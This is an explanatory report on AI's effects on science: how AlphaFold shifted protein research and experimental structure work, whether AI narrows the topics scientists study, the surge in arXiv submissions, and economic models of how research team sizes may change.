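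They did not measure how much either kind of structure improves a later system, so the size of this problem is unknown. The loss could be small where AlphaFold's prediction is right. DeepMind trained AlphaFold partly on its own confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had solved. But a system that learns from predictions can also learn their mistakes, which scientists find through experiments.

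### Do experiments continue out of habit?

Hill and Stein suggest that structural biologists may carry on with laboratory work because it is what they know how to do. Many have tenure, and they have spent years learning skills that a free database might make less valuable. The survey can't rule this out, because it asked respondents whether their own work was still necessary.

One of Mohnen and Gans's results fits this explanation. Compared with proteins with no coverage, fully covered ones had 176% more deposits that neither added a new region, shape or attached molecule nor improved quality. Some of these deposits may be useful checks on a prediction, while others may just be structures that had become easy to produce.

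Publication in leading journals is evidence that other scientists still value experimental structures, though reviewers, like authors, can favor them out of habit. However, in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Baker, Bond and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that some reviewers of grants and papers think AlphaFold has made experiments redundant.

Companies provide a better test, because they have less reason to pay for a structure they don't need. Mohnen and Gans found that companies' follow-up deposits rose by 248% for fully covered proteins relative to uncovered ones, compared with 72% for academic laboratories. This suggests that habit in universities isn't the main explanation, since companies should then have cut back first. However, the difference is only marginally significant, and companies account for just 5% of deposits and keep some structures private.

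There are also good scientific reasons to continue doing experiments. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill says that experiments have quality problems too, so a prediction and an experiment together give more confidence than either alone. Habit probably explains some redundant projects, but not why companies deposited more follow-up structures, or why the extra work included so many new shapes and attached molecules that AlphaFold doesn't predict.

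## What did AlphaFold change beyond structural biology?

Many biologists use protein structures without ever measuring one. After AlphaFold's release, they did more research on proteins whose structures nobody had measured. Early drug research on the same proteins has not clearly increased so far. The specialists who used to compete to predict structures have mostly moved to harder prediction problems or to designing new proteins.

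### Research on proteins without a measured structure

The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues had found that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilisation, but they didn't know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. They suspected that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that Bouncer recognises, and their experiments supported this. Hill told Kellogg Insight that without the prediction, the team would have had to wait and hope for someone else's breakthrough.

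To find out how common such cases are, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database whose curators link proteins to the papers that study them. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample had an experimental structure before July 2021. AlphaFold added little structural information about these proteins but a lot about the rest. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups grew between 2017 and 2024, leaving out papers that reported structures.

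Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that each covered more than one protein. They therefore compared percentage growth.

Research on solved and unsolved proteins grew at similar rates until AlphaFold's release. Research on unsolved proteins then rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and this relative increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024. Papers on what a protein does in the cell increased first, followed from about 2023 by papers on its role in disease. Even after a 40% relative rise, the average solved protein would still get more than six times as many papers as the average unsolved one.

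It is less certain that AlphaFold caused the whole increase. A relative rise of 35% means that there would have been about a quarter fewer papers on unsolved proteins in 2024 if they had grown only as fast as papers on solved ones. But only about 2% of protein papers that year cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. AlphaFold can explain the full rise only if most scientists who relied on it didn't cite it, or if a few papers that used it prompted many others. Both are possible. Biologists might not cite AlphaFold, for example, if they look up a predicted structure as casually as a gene sequence. Papers on unsolved proteins did cite AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, as we would expect if it caused at least part of the rise.

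Hill and Stein also compared very short unsolved proteins with slightly longer ones, because the public database has no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids. Research grew much faster on the longer proteins, which did get predictions, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from a 2-fold to a 200-fold increase. The comparison supports the direction of the main result but gives almost no indication of its size.

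Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They used a language model to pick out 248,191 papers that drew on structural knowledge, then checked which genes each paper mentioned. The share of these papers that involved genes without an experimental structure had been falling before 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend, a relative gain of about 22%. The share of work on human genes that scientists had neglected also stopped falling, and was 29% higher in relative terms than Sun and colleagues would have expected.

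The share in this second result could rise without any change in what scientists chose to study. If a team was going to study an unsolved protein anyway and AlphaFold gave it a structure to discuss, the team's paper would now count as one that uses structural knowledge. Hill and Stein avoid this problem because they count papers on a protein whether or not those papers use its structure. Their study is therefore better evidence that research moved towards unsolved proteins, while Sun and colleagues' results show that more of that research now uses structures.

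### Drugs

Early in the search for a drug, chemists test many small molecules against a protein to see which ones bind to it. ChEMBL, a public database, contains more than 24 million results of such tests, mostly from papers and patents. Hill and Stein repeated their comparison with these data and found no significant change in the testing of unsolved proteins relative to solved ones.

A moderate increase could still have happened. Only 1% of the proteins in the sample had any recorded test, which makes the estimate very imprecise. Drug companies also leave much of their testing unpublished. If Isomorphic Labs, the company DeepMind launched to build on AlphaFold, tested thousands of molecules against an unsolved protein, ChEMBL might have no record of it.

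If there really was no increase, one explanation is that laboratories had already solved the structures of most proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein doubt this, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. But a protein can lack a drug and still have a measured structure, so that figure doesn't rule the explanation out.

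Hill and Stein's other explanation is that a structure alone isn't enough to begin drug discovery. Before chemists test molecules against a protein, they need good evidence that it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Before AlphaFold, biologists knew much less about proteins with unsolved structures than about those with solved ones. On this account, AlphaFold removed a bottleneck for basic research, but drug research on the same proteins still depends on basic research that hasn't been finished. The growth in papers about disease suggests that this work has started.

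Drug research might respond more to AlphaFold 3 and similar systems, which can predict the structure of a protein with a drug attached, than it did to the 2021 release. Either way, patients would benefit much later, if at all, since cheaper early steps did not prevent the long rise in the cost of developing each new drug, known as Eroom's law.

### Scientists who build on AlphaFold

The Innovation Growth Lab, which advises governments on innovation policy, compared scientists and papers. In its report *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced work that cited the main AlphaFold papers directly or through a chain of citations. They matched researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists who had similar records beforehand.

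They also studied people who built on other recent advances in structural biology. This comparison is useful because ambitious scientists tend to adopt new methods of all kinds. If AlphaFold itself caused its users' gains, they should have gained more than people who adopted the other advances.

Google DeepMind supported the study, though the lab says on the report's web page that it kept full control of the methods and analysis.

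Researchers who built on AlphaFold deposited 45 to 49% more experimental structures than the baseline group, a bigger difference than for the other advances. Their structures also tended to be less like known ones, whereas results for the other advances were mixed. The increase is consistent with the nearly constant total number of deposits, because Sun and colleagues found that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for only 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. If the teams behind those papers deposited 45% more than they otherwise would have, the total would rise by only about 7%, which other changes could easily offset.

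The results for practical uses were less consistent:

| Outcome, compared with other structural biology | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research related to disease | no increase | up 9.3% | up 5.0% |
| Citations in clinical articles | almost twice as likely | no clear change | no clear change |
| Citations in patents | more likely | more likely | more likely |

We can probably learn little about AlphaFold in particular from the patent result, because work that built on the other advances had a similar advantage. The clinical result is based on small numbers, as Ampudia Vicente and Richardson had found only 267 clinical publications directly linked to AlphaFold by March 2025.

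They acknowledge that matching can't remove every difference between people who adopt a tool and people who don't. A new grant, for example, might lead a laboratory both to start using AlphaFold and to deposit more structures. The results are good evidence that AlphaFold fits well into experimental work, but weaker evidence of how much it improves that work.

### Who gained?

There is some evidence that a free database helps scientists who can't afford an electron microscope, but also some that the most help goes to those who already have the staff and equipment to follow up a prediction.

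In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) studied papers that 500 universities published in 17 leading journals. They sorted the universities into four groups that had each produced about a quarter of the papers between 2013 and 2018. The top group contained 12 universities, while the bottom group contained 364.

In structural biology, the bottom group's share rose from just over 24% to nearly 29% within two years after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018, and reached 30% by 2023. In other protein research, its share rose from 26% to 30% in the two years after the second AlphaFold. Divakaruni and colleagues found no similar shift in less prestigious protein journals or in papers on other subjects.

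The rise in structural biology seems to have started too early for their explanation. The first AlphaFold was far less accurate than the second, and it is hard to see how it could have helped hundreds of universities publish in leading journals by 2020. Something else, such as the spread of cryo-EM, may have driven the early part of the rise. The increase in other protein research fits the timing of AlphaFold's release much better, although the pandemic was also drawing scientists into the field then.

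Even if AlphaFold caused all of the shift, it left most of the hierarchy among universities in place. The top 12 universities still had about 22% of structural biology papers in 2023, more than 20 times as many per university as the bottom group.

In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields. After AlphaFold's release, structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations. According to Hill and Stein's summary, the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which widened the gap between highly cited researchers and the rest.

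Yu's result and Divakaruni's can both be true. AlphaFold could help a very productive biologist at a university outside the top 12 compete with biologists at Harvard, while less productive colleagues fall further behind. Universities would then become more equal while individual biologists became less equal. But one study counts papers in a few journals and the other counts citations, so we can't be sure that they describe the same change.

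In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied academic laboratories that were already trying to predict protein structures when the first AlphaFold beat them in 2018. He expected laboratory heads with broad interests to shrink their groups, and specialists to expand theirs and hire computer scientists. Hill and Stein report that laboratories run by life science specialists did hire more computer scientists. AlphaFold seems to have increased these laboratories' demand for people who could build something similar, even though it had overtaken their own programs.

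### What happened to structure prediction?

AlphaFold came much closer to replacing the older prediction programs than to replacing experiments. Joe Greener, a researcher in structural bioinformatics (the computational study of protein structures), remembers sorting the 2020 contest results and assuming his script was faulty because one group had won almost everything. He was excited at first, then wondered what the result meant for his field.

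Greener (2025) describes the field's three main activities now. The first is "AlphaFoldology", in which researchers reproduce AlphaFold, retrain it, estimate its errors or adapt it to new uses. The second is training language models on protein sequences. The third is designing new proteins, where research and venture funding have surged because similar AI models can be used for prediction and design. He considers design a clear success, though only a few groups can do the experiments well.

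How a chain of amino acids physically folds is still an open question, but Greener says the researchers who stressed this in 2020 didn't go on to work on it. He notes that folding has fewer practical uses than structure prediction, less data for training AI and no clear measure of success. He would like his colleagues to use the millions of predicted structures to study evolution and how proteins work, and complains that they mostly build more predictors instead. This is one person's view, but it suggests that specialists moved to problems where their existing methods still worked.

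The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that began in 1994 to measure progress on the problem that AlphaFold largely solved. Its organisers now look for proteins that AI handles badly. Their rule of thumb in the call for entries is that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can model it well.

CASP (2026) reports that performance seemed to level off in 2024, after large gains in the previous rounds. The 2026 contest therefore concentrated on areas such as antibodies attached to their targets, proteins bound to possible drugs, and proteins that switch between shapes. More than 100 research groups took part in 2024, and the organisers report more than 100 research centres for 2026, so many teams still compete. According to the news agency Xinhua (2026), a Chinese team came first in several categories with a system that runs several prediction programs and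 picks the best result.

CASP still depends on laboratories for unpublished structures to test the predictions against. Its organisers say the narrower focus has made suitable structures harder to find. Better predictions have therefore made the contest more dependent on difficult experiments.

CASP has kept its competitors but struggled to keep its funding. A record of its NIH grant shows $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year, about what laboratories spend on two to six experimental structures, and a project period that ended in May 2025. In October 2025, Greener wrote that CASP had struggled for funding until Google gave it a reprieve. Funders may have lost interest because the contest's main problem was largely solved, but NIH's budget has also been roughly flat, so projects with plenty left to do have had to compete for money too. Google, which has a stake in structure prediction, now helps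 pay for the contest that evaluates prediction methods.

Google DeepMind has also moved on from the problem. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026 that some members had left, while others had joined Isomorphic Labs or different projects at Google. Many of the moves were made more than a year earlier. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose research helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

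John Moult, who co-founded CASP, doubts that the break-up of the AlphaFold team will do much harm, because outside groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold and the public database is still available. He also says that many related problems remain unsolved. Google seems to have had its own reasons for wanting fewer people on such problems. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* (2026) describes the decision as part of a shift of resources towards Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI model.

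No one appears to have published a count of jobs in structure prediction before and after AlphaFold. Greener mentions companies that assembled biological research groups and sometimes later laid them off, but gives no numbers. The best sign of growth in a related field is attendance at the summer meeting of Rosetta Commons, a group of laboratories that develop software for modelling and designing proteins. According to Colbert (2026), in *Science, Connection, and Community*, the meeting drew more than 600 people in August 2026, its largest attendance yet. That figure includes people who attended online, and a conference can grow without any increase in jobs. Still, it suggests that people remained interested in computational work on proteins after structure prediction stopped dominating it.

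Specialists may soon also face competition from general-purpose AI. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, so a biologist who needs a reliable structure still has good reason to use a specialised program.

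## Does AI spread scientists over more topics or fewer?

After AlphaFold's release, biologists shifted their work somewhat towards proteins whose structures nobody had measured. Across the natural sciences, however, papers that use AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics than papers that don't. The main evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

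### Measuring the range of topics

The papers came from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because many researchers there develop AI methods instead of just using them.

The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on examples from AI journals and conferences, then ran it on every title and abstract to find papers that used AI. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. To check its accuracy, human experts labelled 1,320 papers. BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers it found.

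A second model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each discipline, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random and measured the distance from each group's average position to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

Distances in this space don't translate into numbers of topics, so the result doesn't mean that one topic in 22 has disappeared. A single unusual paper can also determine the distance for a whole group. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which is based on how evenly the papers are distributed.

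The 4.63% is a difference between two sets of papers, not a fall over time. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to the papers they would have written anyway, science would cover as many topics as before. It would narrow only if AI drew scientists away from other topics, and Hao and colleagues didn't measure what AI users would otherwise have studied. A better test would follow the same scientists before and after they started using AI.

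Hao and colleagues also examined how much scientists build on each other's work. Among pairs of papers that cite the same earlier paper, the share in which one cites the other was 22% lower when the earlier paper used AI. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" that gather around popular topics without engaging with each other.

A more benign explanation is that biologists studying unrelated proteins may all cite AlphaFold because they use it as a tool, but have no reason to cite each other. The papers that cite an AI paper also cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cite other papers, which fits this explanation at least as well.

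### The pull of data

Hao and colleagues think AI papers cluster because AI methods need many examples to learn from, so scientists use them on topics that already have large datasets. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, which often have little data, would then get less attention.

AI's share of the papers on a topic tended to be higher when those papers used words such as "data" and "dataset" more often. The correlation was 0.24 in the years to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since 2023. AI's share had almost no correlation with how highly cited or well funded a topic was.

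The correlation of 0.43 is only moderate support, since it means that data-related words account for about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics. AI papers probably also mention datasets more than other papers do, which would create some correlation even if researchers weren't looking for data-rich topics. When Hao and colleagues compared papers within groups of topics with similar amounts of data, the AI papers were still narrower, so the choice of data-rich topics can't be the whole explanation.

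Scientists also concentrate on the same topics without AI, as biologists did when they kept studying familiar genes after the Human Genome Project. AI can supply data as well as use it, which may be why AlphaFold seems to have widened protein research.

### Do successful scientists adopt AI first?

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Most of this gap is probably due to differences between the scientists who use AI and those who don't, rather than to AI itself.

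Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published an AI paper. As in the Kinect study, this makes prolific scientists more likely to be counted. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with five papers would have a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31% chance. AI users would therefore look more productive even if AI had no effect on their productivity.

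A comparison in the study's supplement largely avoids this problem. It matches people who first used AI in the third year of their careers with people who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations. These gains are worthwhile but far smaller than threefold and nearly fivefold. Even these estimates may be too high, since a new grant or an ambitious supervisor could lead a young scientist both to try AI and to publish more.

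The results also provide little evidence about today's AI. About 88% of the papers date from before 2023, and the most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, much older ways of sorting and summarising data. Hao and colleagues found the same patterns in the 4.8 million papers published since 2023, but they call that analysis preliminary. BERT also classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so a chemist who had a language model write all the code for a study would usually count as not using AI.

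A language model could affect the choice of topic differently. It can help a scientist read the literature of an unfamiliar field or write software for a small, messy dataset, and neither task requires a large archive of examples. It is still unclear whether scientists use language models to explore new topics or to write more papers on what they already know.

### New combinations and new ideas

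Two other studies find that individual AI papers are, on average, novel. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared about 698,000 AI papers with 430,000 others, all published between 2004 and 2024. They measured novelty by whether a paper cited an unusual mix of journals and, separately, by whether it introduced a phrase that later papers reused.

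The table shows how many percentage points more likely papers that used AI were to be novel than papers that didn't. The estimates adjust for field, year and features such as the number of authors.

| How the paper used AI | In the top 10% for unusual mixes of journals | Introduced a phrase that others reused |
|---|---|---|
| Applied an existing model | 19.1 | 2.3 |
| Adapted a model to the problem | 12.0 | 10.2 |
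| Developed AI methods | 10.3 | 7.3 |

Scientists who apply an existing model mostly combine things that were already known separately, while those who adapt one are more likely to introduce new concepts. But Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the 19.1 points may be largely automatic. A paper that uses computer vision to study cells has to cite both computer science and biology, and that mix is unusual whether or not the paper contains a good idea.

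The 2.3-point difference is also fragile. Before the adjustments, papers that applied existing models were less likely to introduce a new phrase than papers without AI (17.9% against 22.4%). The advantage of adapting a model is more convincing because it appears in both the raw and the adjusted figures.

*Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a European Commission working paper by Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025), covers about 3 million papers in 80 fields from 2000 to 2022. AI papers were more likely than other papers to introduce new words and phrases, and about 40% more likely to be among the most-cited 1%. But results differed greatly between fields. AI papers did well on both novelty and citations in cancer imaging and research on drug targets, but had little or no advantage in fields such as project estimation. Bianchini and colleagues chose the 80 fields for their heavy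 use of AI or their large output, so the fields aren't a random sample of science.

After adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references, Bianchini and colleagues found that AI papers received only about 3% more citations than others on average. Hao and colleagues, who did not make those adjustments, found that AI papers received almost twice as many citations a year. The samples differ, but the contrast is another reason to distrust the larger figure. Bianchini and colleagues also warn that their own results are correlations, because teams with original ideas may be more inclined to adopt AI.

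These findings are compatible with scientists working on a narrower range of topics. If a hundred teams each apply the same kind of image classifier to a different tissue, every paper contains a new combination of method and tissue, but the papers are still very similar. A field can produce many small novelties like these while fewer people work on anything far from its main topics.

Existing fields can narrow while new ones appear. Hao and colleagues compared papers within each discipline, so their measure might not detect a new speciality that started small and grew. They also found no narrowing in nearly 30% of the more than 200 subfields they examined.

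### More papers, more progress?

In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could increase the number of papers without speeding up science. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox: the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed constant or slowed.

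Narayanan and Kapoor cite a comparison of Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, in which scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite enormous growth in funding and staff. They also note that 90% of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only 50% were. The share of papers that turn research in a new direction has also fallen, according to a measure based on citations. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that each measure has flaws. For example, the AlphaFold paper doesn't count as disruptive under the citation measure.

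Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the growing number of papers may itself slow scientific progress. Scientists can read only so much, so when a field produces more papers, they fall back on the famous ones and miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding the number of papers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

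A review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID found that none had produced a clinically useful tool, because their methods were flawed. Even before generative AI, errors in machine learning had affected over 600 papers in 30 fields.

But the paradox could also arise because breakthroughs are getting harder. If papers double every 12 years and the number of breakthroughs per year stays constant, breakthroughs per paper halve every 12 years. That would happen if the extra papers were useless, but also if the work needed for a breakthrough doubled in that time. In the second case, science would have slowed down much more without the extra papers, and a tool that makes research cheaper would help sustain progress. We can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is right. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that discoveries are simply getting harder, because new tools and new fields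 keep opening up easier problems, but AI could be one of those tools.

Mathematics in 2026 supports the optimistic side. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI models settled other famous problems. These results are recognisable as advances without a citation measure. They probably differ from the COVID papers because they are easier to check. A program can verify a proof within hours, whereas doctors may need a long trial to discover that a diagnostic tool doesn't work. The paradox is likely to be worst in fields where a paper's errors can go undetected for years.

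### The limit on arXiv submissions

The growth in papers is easiest to see at arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its monthly submissions:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. Boboris, writing for arXiv, attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some research faster and easier. arXiv, which relies on volunteer moderators, received almost 9,000 support tickets from the September 2026 submissions, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

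On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, while growth had averaged about 3% a month over the previous two years.

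One month is too short to judge the limit, and submissions might have risen further without it. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can avoid it by taking turns submitting. The limit also wouldn't stop thousands of people from each going from one paper a year to three.

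Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record to what its moderators have time to handle. Scientists with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, she argues, and a limit on papers holds back the good ones along with the bad. (She had an AI organise her complaints into the blog post, which she then revised.) Her criticism is fair in the case of a scientist with three sound papers in a month. But moderators have to sort the papers, and until they have better tools, the queue would be longer or the checking less careful without a limit.

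The arXiv figures are good evidence that papers have become easier to produce. They don't measure whether science has sped up or slowed down, because a submission counts the same whether it contains a breakthrough or nothing new.

### Which fields have grown since 2023?

Computer science has the clearest increase in papers. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, about three times as fast as submissions overall. arXiv tightened its rules on review articles and opinion papers in computer science first, and The Decoder reports that it may do the same in other fields if they get similar waves of AI-generated submissions.

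In the natural sciences, the available figures mostly count papers related to AI. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a Stanford report that the number of these papers rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. Some of them would have appeared without AI, so the increase doesn't show that biology or chemistry grew by that much.

Papers involving generative AI have increased especially fast in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts. Jedlička notes that AI's effects on society have become a major subject of research in these fields. Part of the growth therefore comes from a new topic rather than from AI making research on older topics cheaper.

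The use of AI in writing also varies between fields. Estimates for September 2024 suggest that AI had helped write up to 22% of computer science papers and roughly 9% of mathematics papers. These figures are out of date, and they measure how scientists write, not how many papers they produce.

It is harder still to say which fields have gained people. The main American survey of university research doesn't sort staff by field, and author counts can rise because the same people join more papers. One clue is that AI papers in Hao and colleagues' study averaged 5.6 authors, compared with 6.9 for other papers, mostly because they included fewer scientists who had not yet led a project. If a field's average team shrank from 6.9 to 5.6 authors, the field could publish almost a quarter more papers with the same total number of authorships.

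## Will science need fewer researchers?

Two opposing forces determine how AI changes the demand for researchers.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects of automation on work. Displacement occurs when a machine takes over a task that people used to do. Reinstatement occurs when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which always raises demand for labour. An AI agent that writes the code for an analysis displaces a programmer, but it also creates a new task if somebody has to check that code. Cheaper research can also preserve jobs by making more projects worth doing.

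The two forces don't have to balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in recent decades partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement.

### A model in which teams grow, then shrink

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory in which one leader supplies judgement and members carry out the work. Some tasks will always need a person. The rest are codifiable, meaning that someone can specify them fully enough for AI to do them, and AI takes over more of them as it improves.

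Each task that AI takes over makes the laboratory's work cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it. But the laboratory's researchers do a shrinking share of that work. The team grows at first, while the amount of work rises faster than the researchers' share falls, and gets smaller once the share falls faster.

If every task is codifiable, the team is largest when the automation share reaches

*s*\* = (β − *r*)/(β(1 − *r*)).

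Here *r* is the cost of having AI do a task, as a fraction of the cost of paying a person to do it. The other parameter, β, measures how much the laboratory gains from doing more work under the same leader. If β is 0.6, doubling the work multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. With β at 0.6 and *r* at 0.1, the team is largest when AI does 93% of the tasks.

The table uses these values. Its last column applies the same costs to a laboratory whose budget can't grow, a case outside Fourie's model.

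| Tasks that AI does | Total work done | Members' work | Members' work on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.91 times |
| 90% | 64 times | 6.4 times | 0.53 times |
| 93% | 88 times | 6.5 times | 0.44 times |
| 99% | 255 times | 2.5 times | 0.09 times |

The growth phase depends on the laboratory being able to spend more. In the model, the laboratory's elasticity of demand for work is 1/(1 − β), which is always above 1 (2.5 in this example), so its spending rises as the price of work falls. At the peak, it spends about 15 times as much as it did before AI. A laboratory on a fixed budget would employ fewer people from the start.

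*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a different result from Fourie because it holds the size of the project fixed. As agents become ten times as capable, the best team size for one large project falls from 100 people to 18, without rising first. Whether AI enlarges teams therefore depends on whether those teams take on more work.

In Fourie's model, teams eventually shrink only if tasks that always need a person make up less than 1 − *s*\* of all tasks, or 7.4% in this example. If they make up 30%, the members' work grows to 3.6 times its original level and never falls. To see which fields might qualify, Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from thirty fields by how much physical work they involved. Algebra and theoretical computer science scored zero, while organic chemistry scored above 0.9. Only seven fields scored below the 7.4% threshold.

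The model also leaves out reinstatement, because its list of tasks never changes. If new work created by AI raised the human share above 7.4%, the team would never shrink, even in a field that is fully codifiable today. Checking AI's output could easily take up that much of a laboratory's time.

### A peak between 2026 and 2030?

To estimate when the peak will come, Fourie uses METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. Fourie assumes that AI can do half of all codifiable research tasks once this length matches that of a typical codifiable task. A typical team peaks when AI can do about 91% of these tasks, which would require AI to handle tasks roughly ten times as long as the typical one.

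Fourie ran the calculation 20,000 times with different values for the unknowns. The results for a fully codifiable team depend on how laboratories adopt AI:

| Adoption | Chance of a peak | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and complete | 100% | early 2027 | mid-2026 to early 2028 |
| Complete, after a delay of 6 months to 2 years | 100% | mid-2028 | mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
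| Levels off between 80% and 100% | 50% | mid-2028 | mid-2027 to early 2030 |

These intervals are narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the model itself. Fourie's appendix to *AI and the Research Team* lists the ranges for the main inputs, which are chosen rather than measured: β lies between 0.4 and 0.8, AI costs 5% to 20% as much as a person, and a typical task takes 2 to 24 hours. The limit on adoption matters most. The chance of a peak rises from 11% if adoption stops at 80% to 79% if it stops at 95%. Falling AI prices would also raise the automation share at which teams peak.

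Counting a task as automated when AI succeeds half the time seems generous, since someone has to find and fix the failures. The predicted dates are less believable than the predicted order of fields, in which algebra and theoretical computer science peak before fields that need more human work.

So far there is no sign of either phase. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through December 2025 and found no detectable difference in how team size changed with AI's progress between those whose work was more physical and those whose work was less so. Fourie treats this as a baseline from before AI agents spread, because only 20% of the quantitative social scientists in an early 2026 survey used coding agents regularly. That is reasonable, but the model has therefore yet to pass a test. Fourie proposes one using papers up to the end of 2029.

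### Smaller roles, but not fewer assistants

AI may be changing how teams divide their work before it changes how many people they employ. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) analyzed authors' statements of who did what in 117,211 PLOS ONE papers published between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fewer people contributed to each task than the earlier trend predicted, and each person did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before.

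Bianchini and Coroama attribute the change to AI giving one researcher skills that used to require a second. A biologist who can get coding help from a language model has less need to bring in a programmer. Established teams already have habits about who does what, so they change more slowly. But ChatGPT reached everyone at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group without access, and other changes after the pandemic could have contributed.

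*Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) found that PLoS papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had slightly fewer authors than similar papers with fewer signs, an average of 5.81 compared with 6.07. AI might have replaced a co-author in some of these teams, or small teams might use AI because they have nobody else to help with the writing.

Author lists leave out research assistants, whose coding and data cleaning AI can often do. Economists usually thank their assistants by name, so Fourie could count them in working papers up to October 2026 for *AI and the research assistant* (2026). Among papers from universities, central banks and other institutions, the share crediting an assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six.

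When Fourie compared papers by the same economist, those that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more assistants than the others, which averaged 0.83. They were also about five pages longer, mostly because of longer appendices. The increase in assistants appeared only when economists had used AI for research work such as coding or data analysis, not when they had used it only to help with the writing.

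We would expect this if cheaper analysis led economists to attempt bigger studies. But an ambitious project may need both more assistants and more AI, without either causing the other. Credits also don't measure the number of jobs. If an assistant who used to spend a year on one paper now appears on three, the number of credits triples with no new hiring.

Researchers may still use AI instead of hiring new assistants. Fourie cites a study by Jiang and Wang, which found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with assistants and those without. An economist who can manage with an AI agent has less reason to apply for funding to hire an assistant.

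### Can computing replace researchers?

Economists have also tried to measure how easily computing can replace research staff. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to staff rises when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff. When computing gets cheaper, its share of the budget rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls, leaving a larger share for staff, if it is below 1.

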